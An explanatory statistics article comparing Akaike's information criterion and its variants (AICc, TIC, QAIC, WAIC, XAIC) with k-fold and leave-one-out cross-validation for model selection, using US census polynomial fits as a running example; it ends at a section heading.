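# AIC or cross-validation: how to choose between predictive models

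## Why a good fit to past data is not enough

The statistical model that fits existing data best often predicts new data poorly. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and cross-validation address this problem by comparing models on how well each is likely to predict new data. AIC, which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s, scores a model on the same data used to fit it and subtracts a penalty for the model's parameters. Cross-validation refits the model with part of the data left out and scores it on that part.

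A model can fit past data closely and still predict badly. MathWorks' *Predicting the US Population*, a worked example for its MATLAB software, fits polynomials to the ten US census counts from 1910 to 2000 and extends the curves to 2010. A polynomial of degree one is a straight line, and each further degree allows one more bend. Of the first five degrees, the fifth fits the ten counts most closely, but it predicts a 2010 population of 338.1 million, while the census that year counted 308.7 million.

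### Parameters and likelihood

A statistical model is a probability distribution for the data with some numbers left open. Those numbers are its parameters, and fitting the model means estimating them. Take the straight line:

population = *a* + *b* × time + error

where the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². This model has three parameters: the intercept *a*, the slope *b* and the error variance σ². People tend to forget the variance, but Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, are explicit that it counts, and the count matters to any method that charges by the parameter.

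The likelihood is the probability density that the model, at given parameter values, assigns to the data that actually occurred. Because the errors are independent, the density of the whole data set is a product with one factor per observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which an observation *y* at time *x* contributes

−½ log(2πσ²) − (*y* − *a* − *bx*)² / (2σ²)

Maximum likelihood uses the parameter values that maximize this sum. The intercept and slope appear only in the squared term, so estimating them this way is the same as least squares, the usual way to fit a line. The best value of σ² is then the average squared error. For the ten censuses, the fitted line rises by 21.0 million a decade, with an error standard deviation of 8.2 million.

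### The log score and information loss

Each term in that sum is a log score, the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a model gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. When the model gives probabilities, the best possible score is 0, and a model that called the actual outcome impossible scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, defends this penalty by comparing such a forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. When the model gives densities, the score has no upper limit and depends on the units of measurement, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

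The log score is also "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Other scores share this property, but different proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). So "predicts best" always means best by a particular score. For AIC that is the log score, because maximising the likelihood is the same as maximising the total log score on the fitting data.

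Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 every day. A forecaster who says 0.7 averages a log score of −0.611. One who always says 0.9 averages −0.765, and one who always says 0.6 averages −0.632. The shortfall from −0.611 is the information loss, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average log score lost by using a model instead of the process that produced the data. Here it comes to 0.154 for the forecaster at 0.9 and 0.022 for the one at 0.6. In general, for a process *f* and a model *g*,

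information loss = average of log *f*(*y*) − average of log *g*(*y*)

with both averages taken over data that *f* produces.

Nobody knows *f* in a real problem, but we can still compare models without it. The first term contains only *f*, so it is the same for every candidate model and cancels when we compare two of them. The gap between the two rain forecasters is 0.132 whether we subtract their information losses or their expected log scores, and we could estimate it from a long enough record of wet and dry days without knowing the 0.7. Burnham and Anderson build their whole account of AIC on this cancellation. Without the constant, we can estimate which model loses less information, and by how much, but not how much the better one loses.

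We still need to estimate each model's expected log score on new data. The natural estimate, the average log score on the data already in hand, tends to be too high because the models were fitted to that same data.

### Overfitting and optimism

Two models are nested when the smaller is the larger with some parameters fixed. The straight line is a quadratic whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, and the quadratic is a special case of the cubic. An exponential growth curve and a quadratic are not nested, since neither contains the other. The larger of two nested models can always match the smaller one's fit by setting the extra parameters to their fixed values. So adding parameters in this way never lowers the maximised likelihood, and in practice nearly always raises it, even when the extra parameters correspond to nothing real. Balakrishnan (2019) gives a simple example in *Intermediate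 Statistics*, his Carnegie Mellon lecture notes. The data come from a normal distribution whose mean is exactly zero. One model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates it. The second model fits better with probability one, even though its extra parameter is unnecessary.

For the census data, the table gives each curve's average log score on the ten counts used to fit it and the log score of its forecast for 2010, using the fitted error variance without adjustment. *A Sixty-Year Old Program for Predicting the Future* (Moler, 2024) gives the 2010 count. The scores follow from the formula above, with population in millions.

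| Curve | Parameters | Average log score, 1910–2000 | Forecast for 2010 (millions) | Log score of the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 3 | −3.52 | 290.1 | −5.6 |
| Quadratic | 4 | −2.51 | 313.1 | −3.1 |
| Cubic | 5 | −2.48 | 309.2 | −2.0 |
| Quartic | 6 | −2.46 | 304.4 | −3.1 |
| Fifth degree | 7 | −2.07 | 338.1 | −119.8 |

The third column necessarily improves all the way down, but the last column doesn't. The line underfits, meaning it is too stiff to follow a population whose growth had sped up. The fifth-degree curve overfits, meaning its extra bends match accidents of those ten counts that did not carry over to the eleventh. Overfitting also makes a model overconfident. Here the close fit shrank the estimated error to 1.9 million, which put the true count 15 standard deviations from the forecast and made the score even worse. A ninth-degree curve would pass through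 all ten points exactly, and its likelihood would rise without limit as the error variance went to zero.

The census is a slightly unfair example, because it mixes overfitting with extrapolation. Polynomials rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data, and Moler considers those of any degree unsuitable for forecasting population. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had this problem in May 2020, when it published a "cubic fit" to US covid deaths that projected almost none by the middle of that month, while daily tolls were still at record highs. According to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020), economists and statisticians attacked the curve at once. The Council had described it as a way to visualise data.

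In *Evaluating Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2019) used a simulation to test prediction without extrapolation. Shalizi drew 20 points from a known quadratic with random noise added, fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 9 to them, and tested each polynomial on 20,000 new points from the same source. Error on the original 20 points fell steadily as the degree rose. On the new points, the quadratic had the lowest error, and the higher-degree polynomials, which had fitted the original points better, did much worse.

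Shalizi explains that a model's score on the data used to fit it depends on both how good the model is and how well it matches that sample by chance. Fitting selects the parameter values with the best score, whether that comes from quality or chance, and a more flexible model has more ways to match the sample by chance. A model's optimism is the amount by which its score on its own fitting data exceeds its expected score on new data.

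The term "optimism" goes back at least to *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986), which measures it with simple error rates. Efron fitted a two-parameter model to predict from distance whether a professional football field-goal kick would succeed. Fitted to 100 kicks, it got 31 wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. Fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, the same model got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. In a separate simulation with 20 observations per trial, the error rate averaged 0.254 on the fitting data and 0.342 on new data, a large gap for a model with so few parameters.

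For least squares, the size of the optimism is known exactly. If a regression has *p* coefficients, *n* observations and error variance σ², and new outcomes arise at the same values of the predictors, then the mean squared error on the fitting data understates the error on the new outcomes by 2σ²*p*/*n* on average. Half of this gap arises because the fitted coefficients absorb some of the noise in the old data, which makes the old errors look small, and the other half because the absorbed noise distorts the predictions of new outcomes. Efron's kicks roughly follow the same pattern, with about five times the optimism when a fifth of the data is used, even though they involve another kind of model and another measure of error.

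One remedy is to estimate the optimism and subtract it, as AIC does with its penalty for each parameter. The other is to score each model on data not used to fit it, as cross-validation does by holding some data back. With either safeguard, it is legitimate to fit a model to facts already known. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), a paper in the philosophy of science, suggests that the practice is defective only when the method does not guard against overfitting.

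Extra parameters are less closely tied to bad predictions than they once seemed. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, fitted least-squares models with up to 300 features to 100 observations. As the number of features grew, the prediction error fell, rose, and then fell again once the features outnumbered the observations, a pattern called double descent. The model that predicted best fitted the 100 observations perfectly. When such models predict well, it is because of how the fitting procedure chooses among the many perfect fits, which a count of parameters does not capture. The older view, that too many parameters lead to bad predictions, holds up well for the small models that people usually compare with AIC.

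### Three different questions

Much of the argument over model selection comes from people answering different questions. There are at least three:

- Which model will predict best when fitted to this much data?
- Which model is true?
- How accurate will the chosen model be?

With limited data, the true model often doesn't predict best. Balakrishnan's two models show this if the true mean is 0.2 and the error variance is 1. The model that fixes the mean at zero is then false, which adds 0.04 to its average squared prediction error however much data there is. The model that estimates the mean is true, but the noise in its estimate adds 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. This is 0.1 with 10 observations, so the false model predicts better, but it falls to 0.01 with 100, where the true model predicts better. The two models predict equally well with 25 observations.

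Shmueli (2010) shows in *To Explain or to Predict?* that, in regression generally, leaving out predictors that matter improves forecasts whenever the noise from estimating their coefficients outweighs what they add beyond the other predictors. This is more likely when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the predictors are highly correlated with one another. The best model for prediction therefore depends on the sample size, and an analyst who later collects ten times the data should expect a larger model to predict better. Burnham and Anderson go further and deny that any model is true. On their view, the question of which model is true has no answer, though many statisticians still ask it and some methods are designed to answer it.

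A method can rank models correctly while misjudging how accurate each one is, because an error common to all of them cancels in the comparison but remains in the forecast. The model that wins a comparison has usually been a little lucky too, for the same reason that a fitted model has. The cubic missed the 2010 census by only half a million people, although its typical miss on the ten counts used to fit it was 2.9 million. Its 2010 result was a poor guide to its accuracy in 2020, when the same curve predicted 338.6 million people and the census counted 331.4 million.

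## What AIC estimates and what its penalty assumes

AIC estimates the log score that a model would get on new data after being fitted to a sample like the present one. Its penalty is one unit of log score for each parameter. This penalty is derived from assumptions that real data often violate, and most related criteria relax one or another of them.

### The target

Imagine two independent samples of *n* observations from the same process. Fit the model to one of them by maximum likelihood, then add up the fitted model's log scores on the other. Akaike's target is the average of that total over all such pairs of samples. Burnham and Anderson (2002), in *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, write it as

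E_y E_x [log *g*(*x* | θ̂(*y*))]

where *y* is the sample used for fitting, *x* is the fresh sample, *g* is the model and θ̂(*y*) stands for the parameter values fitted to *y*. The average over *y* makes this a statement about what usually happens when someone fits the model to *n* observations.

Akaike's estimate of the target is the maximised log-likelihood minus *K*, the number of estimated parameters. Akaike then multiplied by −2, for what the original paper called "historical reasons", which gives

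AIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2*K*

The multiplication turns the scale upside down, so lower is better, but it has no effect on which model wins.

### Where the penalty comes from

Let θ̂ be the fitted parameter values and θ₀ the values with the highest expected log score on new data. We can get from the model's score on its own data to its expected score on new data in three steps:

1. Stay with the fitting data and replace θ̂ with θ₀. The total log score falls, because θ̂ is the maximum on these data. The average fall is about *K*/2.
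2. Keep θ₀ and replace the fitting data with new data. The average change is zero, because θ₀ doesn't depend on which sample we happened to draw.
3. Stay with the new data and go back from θ₀ to θ̂. The expected score falls again, because θ₀ is the best value there. The average fall is again about *K*/2.

The two falls in log-likelihood add up to *K*, which is the optimism. Each is about *K*/2 because a smooth log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its peak, so moving away from the peak lowers the log-likelihood by half the squared distance, with distance measured in standard errors. The squared distance between a parameter's estimate and its target averages one squared standard error, so each parameter adds about a half to each fall.

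In the simplest case, the data are normal with variance 1 and we estimate only the mean μ, using the sample mean *m*. The log-likelihood of the fitting data is higher at *m* than at μ by *n*(*m* − μ)²/2. On *n* new observations, it is lower at *m* by the same amount on average. Since (*m* − μ)² averages 1/*n*, each difference averages exactly ½ at any sample size, and the two add up to 1 for the one parameter.

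The middle step averages zero across samples but is not zero in any one sample. Kitagawa (2025) points out in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* that its variance grows in proportion to *n*. With 100 normal observations, its standard deviation is about 7, much more than the penalty for a model with two or three parameters. Similar models scored on the same data share most of this variation, so it largely cancels when we compare them.

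### The least-squares form

For a regression with independent normal errors of constant variance, the fitted variance is RSS/*n*, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. Putting that into the normal log-likelihood gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

AIC = *n* log(RSS/*n*) + 2*K*

An extra parameter lowers AIC only if it multiplies RSS by less than exp(−2/*n*). With 50 observations it has to reduce RSS by more than about 4%, and with 10 by more than about 18%.

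Burnham and Anderson warn that regression software usually calculates the error variance by dividing RSS by something smaller than *n*, which gives the wrong value for the formula. Leaving the error variance out of the parameter count *K* in every model doesn't change the AIC ranking, but it can make the ranking from the small-sample version below wrong, because that version's penalty is not proportional to *K*.

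### When the model is wrong

Akaike's derivation assumes that the model contains the true distribution. This seems like a fatal premise for a method whose main advocates deny that true models exist. The Japanese statistician Kei Takeuchi removed it in 1976, at the price of a more complicated penalty. Ding, Diao and colleagues (2020), in *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning*, give the derivation, which follows the same steps as before but uses two matrices:

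- *V* is the curvature of the expected log score at θ₀, or how sharply the score falls as the parameters move away from their best values.
- *J* is the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log score at θ₀.

In large samples the estimates vary around θ₀ with variance *V*⁻¹*JV*⁻¹/*n*. The two falls then sum to the trace of *V*⁻¹*J* (the sum of its diagonal entries). Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) uses this trace in place of *K*. If the model is true, *J* equals *V*, so the trace is *K* and TIC reduces to AIC.

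A normal distribution with unknown mean and variance has two parameters, but Kitagawa calculated that the trace is 3.5 when the data come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. In simulations with 1,600 observations, the optimism was 3.50, so AIC's correction of 2 was much too small.

To use TIC, we have to estimate the trace. In this example it depends on the fourth power of the deviations from the mean, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. With 25 Laplace observations, the estimated trace averaged 2.59, while the true optimism was 3.87. With 25 normal observations, it averaged 1.88, which was further from the true optimism of 2.27 than the 2 that AIC uses. A model with 20 parameters needs two 20-by-20 matrices, and Burnham and Anderson advise against TIC unless the sample is very large. For neural networks, even computing the trace is impractical,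 so *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) approximates it from the matrices' diagonals alone.

Ding and colleagues are more favorable to TIC, particularly for nonlinear models. They observe that AIC gives two neural networks the same penalty if they have the same number of neurons, even if the neurons are connected differently. TIC also matches the leave-one-out log score in large samples, according to *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters* (2026).

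The usual defence of AIC is that a badly wrong model can be recognised by its poor fit. Van Ommen (2015) argues in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* that the misfit grows in proportion to the sample size, while the error in the penalty does not. In the same example, the best normal distribution loses 0.072 per observation to the true Laplace distribution. Over 100 observations the misfit is 7.2, and AIC's penalty for the normal model is only 1.6 too small. Over 25 observations the misfit is 1.8 and the penalty is 1.9 too small. The defence is therefore good in this case for samples of 100 or more, but weak for small samples, where people most need help.

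### Small samples

The parabola in the derivation is a large-sample approximation. In a small sample the fitted error variance tends to be too small, and the log score on new data divides the squared errors by it, so an underestimate costs more than the parabola allows. The correction for this is AICc, which Nariaki Sugiura proposed in 1978 and Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai developed further in 1989:

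AICc = AIC + 2*K*(*K* + 1)/(*n* − *K* − 1)

This is the same as multiplying the penalty 2*K* by *n*/(*n* − *K* − 1). For the two-parameter normal model with 25 observations, it gives an optimism of 2.273, compared with Kitagawa's simulated value of 2.272.

The correction grows quickly as *K* approaches *n*. The fifth-degree census curve has seven parameters for ten counts, so its penalty rises from 14 under AIC to 70 under AICc. With nine parameters and ten counts the formula would divide by zero.

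Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc whenever *n*/*K* is below about 40, taking *K* from the largest model in the set and using the same criterion for every model. That threshold is cautious, since a model with 5 parameters and 200 observations is exactly at it and has a penalty of 10 under AIC and 10.3 under AICc. AICc approaches AIC as the sample grows, so using it every time does no harm.

AICc's formula is exact only for linear regression with normal errors. Other models have their own corrections, some of which are hard to derive, but AICc often comes close. When Kitagawa fitted a Laplace distribution to 25 Laplace observations, the optimism was 2.274, almost exactly what AICc gives.

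### Dependent data

Suppose someone duplicates every row of a data set and analyses all the rows as if they were independent. Every difference in log-likelihood between models doubles, though the data contain no new information. The penalty does not change, so AIC favours models that are too large.

Milder versions of this are common. Canada geese often mate for life, and a pair behaves more like one bird than two, so a survival study that treats them as independent overstates its sample. For such counts Burnham and Anderson divide the log-likelihood by an inflation factor *ĉ*:

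QAIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood / *ĉ* + 2*K*

They estimate *ĉ* once, from the largest model, by dividing the chi-square statistic (a standard measure of misfit for counts) by its degrees of freedom. They add one to *K* because *ĉ* is also estimated. If every goose came in a perfectly matched pair, *ĉ* would be about 2 and would correct for the double counting. They expect values between 1 and 4. A value of 6 to 10 usually means that the model has the wrong structure, and dividing by *ĉ* would hide the problem.

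AIC doesn't require independent data if the model describes the dependence, but describing it can be difficult. Physicists who simulate the strong nuclear force fit curves to highly correlated points, and they often have too little data to estimate the correlations reliably, so they alter the estimated correlation matrix to keep the fit stable. Laudicina (2026) explains in *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* that the penalty then becomes a trace again, and the value of AIC depends on the alteration. It is therefore unsafe to compare fits to different parts of the data that needed different alterations. Laudicina derives a criterion that, on average, doesn't depend on the alteration, and tests it on simulation data of this kind.

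### Jumps and parameters without a unique best value

The parabola also requires a smooth log-likelihood with a single maximum. The Laplace distribution's log-likelihood isn't smooth, because it has a kink at every observation, and TIC isn't defined for it. AIC's penalty is still about right. With 1,600 Laplace observations, Kitagawa found an optimism of 2.02 for the two parameters.

*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) studies trends made of separate pieces, where the analyst estimates the dates at which one piece gives way to the next. If the trend jumps at such a date, the date adds 6 to AIC instead of the usual 2, so anyone who uses the standard penalty will tend to find too many jumps. The penalty is larger because the fit changes abruptly as a candidate date moves past each observation, and maximising the likelihood picks the nearby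 date that happens to fit the noise best. If the pieces join up and only the slope changes, the estimate of the date behaves normally and adds 2. Nakajima and Ninomiya applied their criterion to UK covid case counts, and the results suggested that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not have been real.

Some models, which statisticians call singular, have no unique best parameter values. An example is a mixture of two normal groups fitted to data that come from only one group. If the second group's share is zero, its mean can take any value without changing the predictions. There is then no peak for a parabola to describe, and counting that mean as a full parameter has no justification.

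The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Sumio Watanabe published in 2010, handles these cases. It is a Bayesian method, so fitting produces a distribution over parameter values, called the posterior. WAIC scores each observation by its average probability over the posterior. For the penalty, it computes the variance of each observation's log probability across the posterior and adds up these variances. The sum is WAIC's effective number of parameters, and on AIC's scale the penalty is twice that.

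For a normal mean with known variance and a vague prior, the sum is about 1, matching the ordinary parameter count. The mean of an empty group adds nothing, because changing it doesn't change any probability. A prior that keeps a parameter near some value also reduces the sum, because the parameter can then adjust less to the data.

### Counting flexibility instead of parameters

Many fitting methods outside Bayesian statistics hold their parameters back too, and for them *K* is too large. A better count comes from asking how closely each fitted value follows its own observation:

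effective parameters = (1/σ²) × sum over observations of Cov(fitted value, observed value)

Here σ² is the error variance and Cov is the covariance over repeated samples. A method that ignores the data has zero degrees of freedom, and one that reproduces every observation has *n*. Least squares with *p* coefficients has exactly *p*, and halving every fitted value would reduce that to *p*/2. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, justifies this measure by showing that the optimism in total squared error equals 2σ² times the degrees of freedom for any fitting method, as long as the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

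The lasso, a popular example, is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which shrinks them all and sets some to exactly zero. Its effective number of parameters is the average number of nonzero coefficients. Using the data to choose which predictors to keep raises the effective number above this count, but the shrinkage lowers it by exactly the same amount.

### Searching many models

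Best-subset selection tries every combination of predictors and fits the chosen ones by ordinary least squares. Because it doesn't shrink the coefficients, nothing offsets the effective parameters that the search adds. Tibshirani simulated this with 20 observations and 10 candidate predictors. When the method kept slightly fewer than 3 predictors on average, it used about 9 effective parameters. An analyst who computed AIC for the final model would count only the remaining coefficients, and so would correct for only about a third of the optimism created by the search and the fitting.

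In a large sample, adding a predictor unrelated to the outcome still lowers AIC about 16% of the time. With 20 such predictors, independent of one another, the chance that at least one lowers AIC is 97%. AIC is roughly unbiased for a model chosen before seeing the data, but when many models are compared, the lowest AIC is usually low partly by chance.

The number of effective parameters that a search adds depends on the data. In a case Tibshirani worked out with 100 unrelated predictors, the search alone added up to nearly 50. *Excess Optimism* (2016) proves an upper limit of 2.29 effective parameters per candidate predictor, which is too loose to serve as a penalty. *On the Use of Information Criteria for Subset Selection* (2019) finds that criteria using the naive parameter count can be greatly biased after such a search, and describes finding a log-score criterion that accounts for the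 search as an unsolved challenge.

The practical remedy is to compare a few models chosen in advance. Burnham and Anderson report seeing analyses that fitted more than a million models to between 60 and 200 observations, which they consider unreasonable. They allow large searches when prediction is the only objective, but this exception seems hard to justify, because searching many models makes the selected model's predictions look more accurate than they are.

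### Rules for comparing AIC values

AIC values are comparable only if every model gives a probability, or a density, to the same data in the same units.

AIC values are comparable only between models fitted to the same observations. Burnham and Anderson give the example of one regression fitted to 140 observations and another to 133, after someone deleted seven outliers. The second log-likelihood has seven fewer terms, and the missing terms are the ones with the poorest fit. Software can cause the same problem unnoticed by dropping rows in which a predictor is missing. Differencing a time series also changes the data.

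The response must be on the same scale. Suppose one model describes *y* and another describes log *y*, both with normal errors. The density of *y* under the second model is the density of log *y* multiplied by 1/*y*, so its AIC on the scale of *y* is

AIC for *y* = AIC for log *y* + 2 × sum of log *y*

Suppose 20 observations of *y* have a geometric mean of 100, and the AIC is 170 for a model of *y* and −10 for a model of log *y*. To put the second AIC on the same scale as the first, we add 2 × 20 × log 100, or 184.2, which gives 174.2. The model of *y* therefore has the lower AIC by 4.2, although the uncorrected values favored the model of log *y* by 180.

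When models use different distributions, AIC must include every constant in the log-likelihood. The short least-squares formula leaves out *n*(1 + log 2π), which doesn't affect comparisons between two regressions with normal errors. But if we compare the result with the full AIC of, say, a Laplace model, the regression gets an undeserved advantage of 2.84 for each observation. For a sample of 20, the advantage is 57, which can outweigh a real difference between the models.

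The models don't have to be nested, and the order in which we fit them is irrelevant.

### A ranking without a pass mark

AIC estimates only differences in information loss between models, so it can't show whether the best model in the set is any good. Measuring a price in cents instead of dollars adds 9.2 per observation to every model's AIC and changes nothing else. Burnham and Anderson have seen the lowest AIC in a set of models range from large negative numbers up to 340,000.

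If all the candidates are bad, AIC will still rank one of them first. Checking whether that model is adequate requires other methods, such as looking for patterns in its errors or testing its predictions on data not used to fit it.

### New cases at new inputs

In regression, the usual AIC also assumes that the fresh sample in its derivation has new outcomes but the same predictor values. For a curve fitted to the censuses of 1910 to 2000, AIC therefore estimates how well the curve would predict a rerun of those ten censuses, but a forecaster needs to know how well it would predict later ones.

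Van Ommen derives a penalty for new inputs. It replaces 2*K* with *K* + κ, where κ depends on where the new cases lie. For a linear model with an estimated error variance and a single new case,

κ = *n* × *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x* + 1

where *X* is the table of inputs used for fitting, with one row per observation, and *x* holds the inputs of the new case. The *K* stands for the half of the optimism that arises on the fitting data, doubled because AIC doubles everything, and κ does the same for the half that arises on new data. If the new cases repeat the old inputs, κ averages *K* and the result is AIC. Far from the old inputs, small errors in the coefficients produce large errors in the prediction, and κ grows.

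For the census curves and the year 2010, the formula gives the straight line a penalty of 8.7, compared with AIC's 6. It gives the fifth-degree curve a penalty of 379, compared with AIC's 14. These penalties don't include a small-sample correction, which van Ommen also provides.

Van Ommen's general method, XAIC, uses the inputs of all the future cases, or their distribution if only that is known. The version for a single new case is FAIC, with F for "focused". AIC is biased towards large models even when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, because new cases will sometimes fall in gaps between the old inputs or outside their range. In van Ommen's experiments with linear models, XAIC and FAIC predicted better than AIC, BIC and several other methods when the new inputs differed substantially from the old. However, FAIC may choose a different model for each prediction,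 which makes the results hard to interpret.

Both criteria still assume that the model is true, including at the new inputs. The penalty of 379 covers only the noise from estimating the coefficients of a fifth-degree curve and extending the curve by a decade. It does not account for the possibility that the population follows some other pattern.

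## What cross-validation estimates and what it assumes

Cross-validation scores each model on data not used to fit it, so it needs no formula for the optimism and avoids the assumptions behind AIC's penalty. But it still makes assumptions about how the observations are related and what the analyst did with the held-out data beforehand.

### The procedure

The original applications were in multiple regression, according to the review *Cross-Validation Methods* (2000). The usual version today is k-fold cross-validation:

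1. Divide the *n* observations at random into *k* parts of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other *k* − 1.
3. Predict each observation in the fold set aside, and score each prediction.
4. Do the same for every other fold.
5. Average the *n* scores.

Five or ten folds are common. To compare several models, we use the same folds for all of them. We use the *k* fitted models only for scoring, and normally refit the chosen model to all the data.

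If every fold is a single observation, this is leave-one-out. It involves no random division, so it always gives the same answer, but it seems to require *n* fits. For least squares, one fit is enough:

left-out error = (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) / (1 − *h*ᵢ)

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the ordinary fitted value, and *h*ᵢ is the leverage of observation *i*, which is how far its fitted value moves when *y*ᵢ rises by one unit. To derive the formula, let *ỹ*ᵢ be the prediction from the model fitted without observation *i*. If we put the observation back with the value *ỹ*ᵢ, it lies on the fitted curve, so the fit does not change. Moving *y*ᵢ to *ỹ*ᵢ therefore moves the fitted value from *ŷ*ᵢ to *ỹ*ᵢ, which gives *ŷ*ᵢ − *ỹ*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ỹ*ᵢ). Rearranging gives the formula.

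For a straight line through ten equally spaced dates, as in the census data, the leverage is 0.345 at each end and 0.103 at the two middle dates. Leaving an observation out therefore enlarges its error by 53% at the ends and 11% in the middle. The log score also requires the error variance without observation *i*. We can calculate it from the same fit, because removing the observation lowers the residual sum of squares by (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²/(1 − *h*ᵢ).

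### Any fitting method and any score

Cross-validation needs only a procedure that takes data and returns predictions, whereas AIC needs a maximised likelihood and a parameter count. Cross-validation can therefore score a decision tree, a rule that averages the five most similar past cases, or a spreadsheet formula. The score can be squared error, the share of wrong classifications or the money lost by acting on the forecast. If it is the log score, the same rules about data and units apply as for AIC.

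Cross-validation also helps with searches such as best-subset selection, which can overfit in ways that AIC's parameter count misses. If we repeat the whole search within each fold, the held-out scores reflect this overfitting, and we don't have to work out how many parameters the search is equivalent to.

### Error at a smaller sample size

In *k*-fold cross-validation, each model is fitted to only a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of the data. The result estimates how well the procedure predicts when fitted to that smaller sample, which is usually a little worse than when fitted to the full one.

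The size of the difference is known exactly for least squares with normally distributed predictors, if the linear model is true. The table uses 100 observations and 20 coefficients, and its values follow from a formula that *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) gives for the error at new predictor values.

| What we estimate | Observations used in each fit | Expected squared error, as a multiple of σ² |
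| --- | --- | --- |
| New outcomes at the old predictor values | 100 | 1.200 |
| New outcomes at new predictor values | 100 | 1.253 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 1.256 |
| Ten folds | 90 | 1.290 |
| Five folds | 80 | 1.339 |

The first row is the squared-error version of AIC's target. Cross-validation comes closer to the error a forecaster usually wants to estimate, because the held-out cases have their own predictor values. With five folds, though, it overstates the error by about 7%.

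In large samples the overstatement is roughly *c*/(*n*(*k* − 1)), where *c* depends on the model. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, attributes this result to Prabir Burman. Since *c* is generally bigger for larger models, using few folds in effect penalizes them more. For example, the two earlier models of a mean whose true value is 0.2 predict equally well with 25 observations. With 30 observations the larger model is better, but five-fold cross-validation fits both to 24, where the smaller one is better.

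Leave-one-out almost eliminates this bias. Burn argues that its estimates may vary no more from sample to sample than those from fewer folds, contrary to a common objection.

### Average error and the error of one model

Cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models fitted to many data sets of the same kind than at estimating the error of the particular model an analyst has fitted.

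Bates and colleagues prove this for least squares with normal errors and a true linear model. The true error of the fitted model depends on how far its coefficients are from the correct ones. The cross-validation errors depend only on the residuals from the full fit, which are independent of the estimated coefficients. So, for given predictor values, cross-validation provides no information about how close this sample's coefficients are to the correct ones. Cross-validation on another sample with the same predictor values would estimate this model's error equally well.

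They checked the result by simulation, with 100 observations and 20 predictors, and found that cross-validation was more accurate for the average error than for the error of the model in hand. In logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, the two were weakly correlated. The distinction matters most when the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. With few predictors and a large sample, the average error is nearly the same as the error of the model in hand.

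AIC is no better in this respect. Bates and colleagues prove the same result for its squared-error counterpart, Mallows's *C*p, and for setting aside a single test set and then refitting to all the data. The average is still the right target for choosing between procedures. Someone about to rely on one fitted model can learn more about it from fresh data.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

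The *n* held-out errors in cross-validation are not independent, but the usual margin of error for the estimate, their standard deviation divided by √*n*, treats them as if they were.

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Coverage was also poor in ordinary least squares with only 20 predictors, until the sample reached about 400.

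The errors are correlated because every observation helps to fit the models that predict the others. Two observations in the same fold share a fitted model, and two in different folds are predicted by models with most of their data in common. If an unusual observation spoils one fit, it spoils nearly all of them. Write *a*₁ for the variance of one held-out error, *a*₂ for the covariance of two errors in the same fold and *a*₃ for the covariance of two in different folds. The variance of the average error is then

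*a*₁/*n* + *a*₂(*n*/*k* − 1)/*n* + *a*₃(*n* − *n*/*k*)/*n*

The usual calculation keeps only the first term. The covariances can matter even when each one is tiny, because there are so many pairs. In the example with 90 observations, the usual estimate of the variance was too small by a factor of 2.65. An average correlation of about 0.02 between errors is enough to produce that.

Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator based on a single run of cross-validation can estimate this variance without bias in general. From one run we can average the squared errors, the products of errors in the same fold and the products of errors in different folds. These averages have expected values *a*₁ + μ², *a*₂ + μ² and *a*₃ + μ², where μ is the unknown expected error. Applying the three weights in the variance formula to these averages gives the variance plus μ², because the weights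 add up to 1, and they would have to add up to 0 to remove μ². An unbiased estimator can exist in special cases that assume more about the data. *Unbiased estimator for the variance of the leave-one-out cross-validation estimator* (2020) provides one for a Bayesian normal model with known variance.

Bates and colleagues use more computation instead. They set one fold aside, run cross-validation on the others, and compare the resulting estimate with the actual error on the fold set aside. The squared difference, minus the part due to that fold's small size, estimates the squared error of cross-validation. They average this over many random divisions. In a setting almost the same as the first example, the method cut the miss rate from 28% to 13% but made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. With the ten folds and 200 random divisions they used, it requires 20,000 model fits.

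### Comparing two models observation by observation

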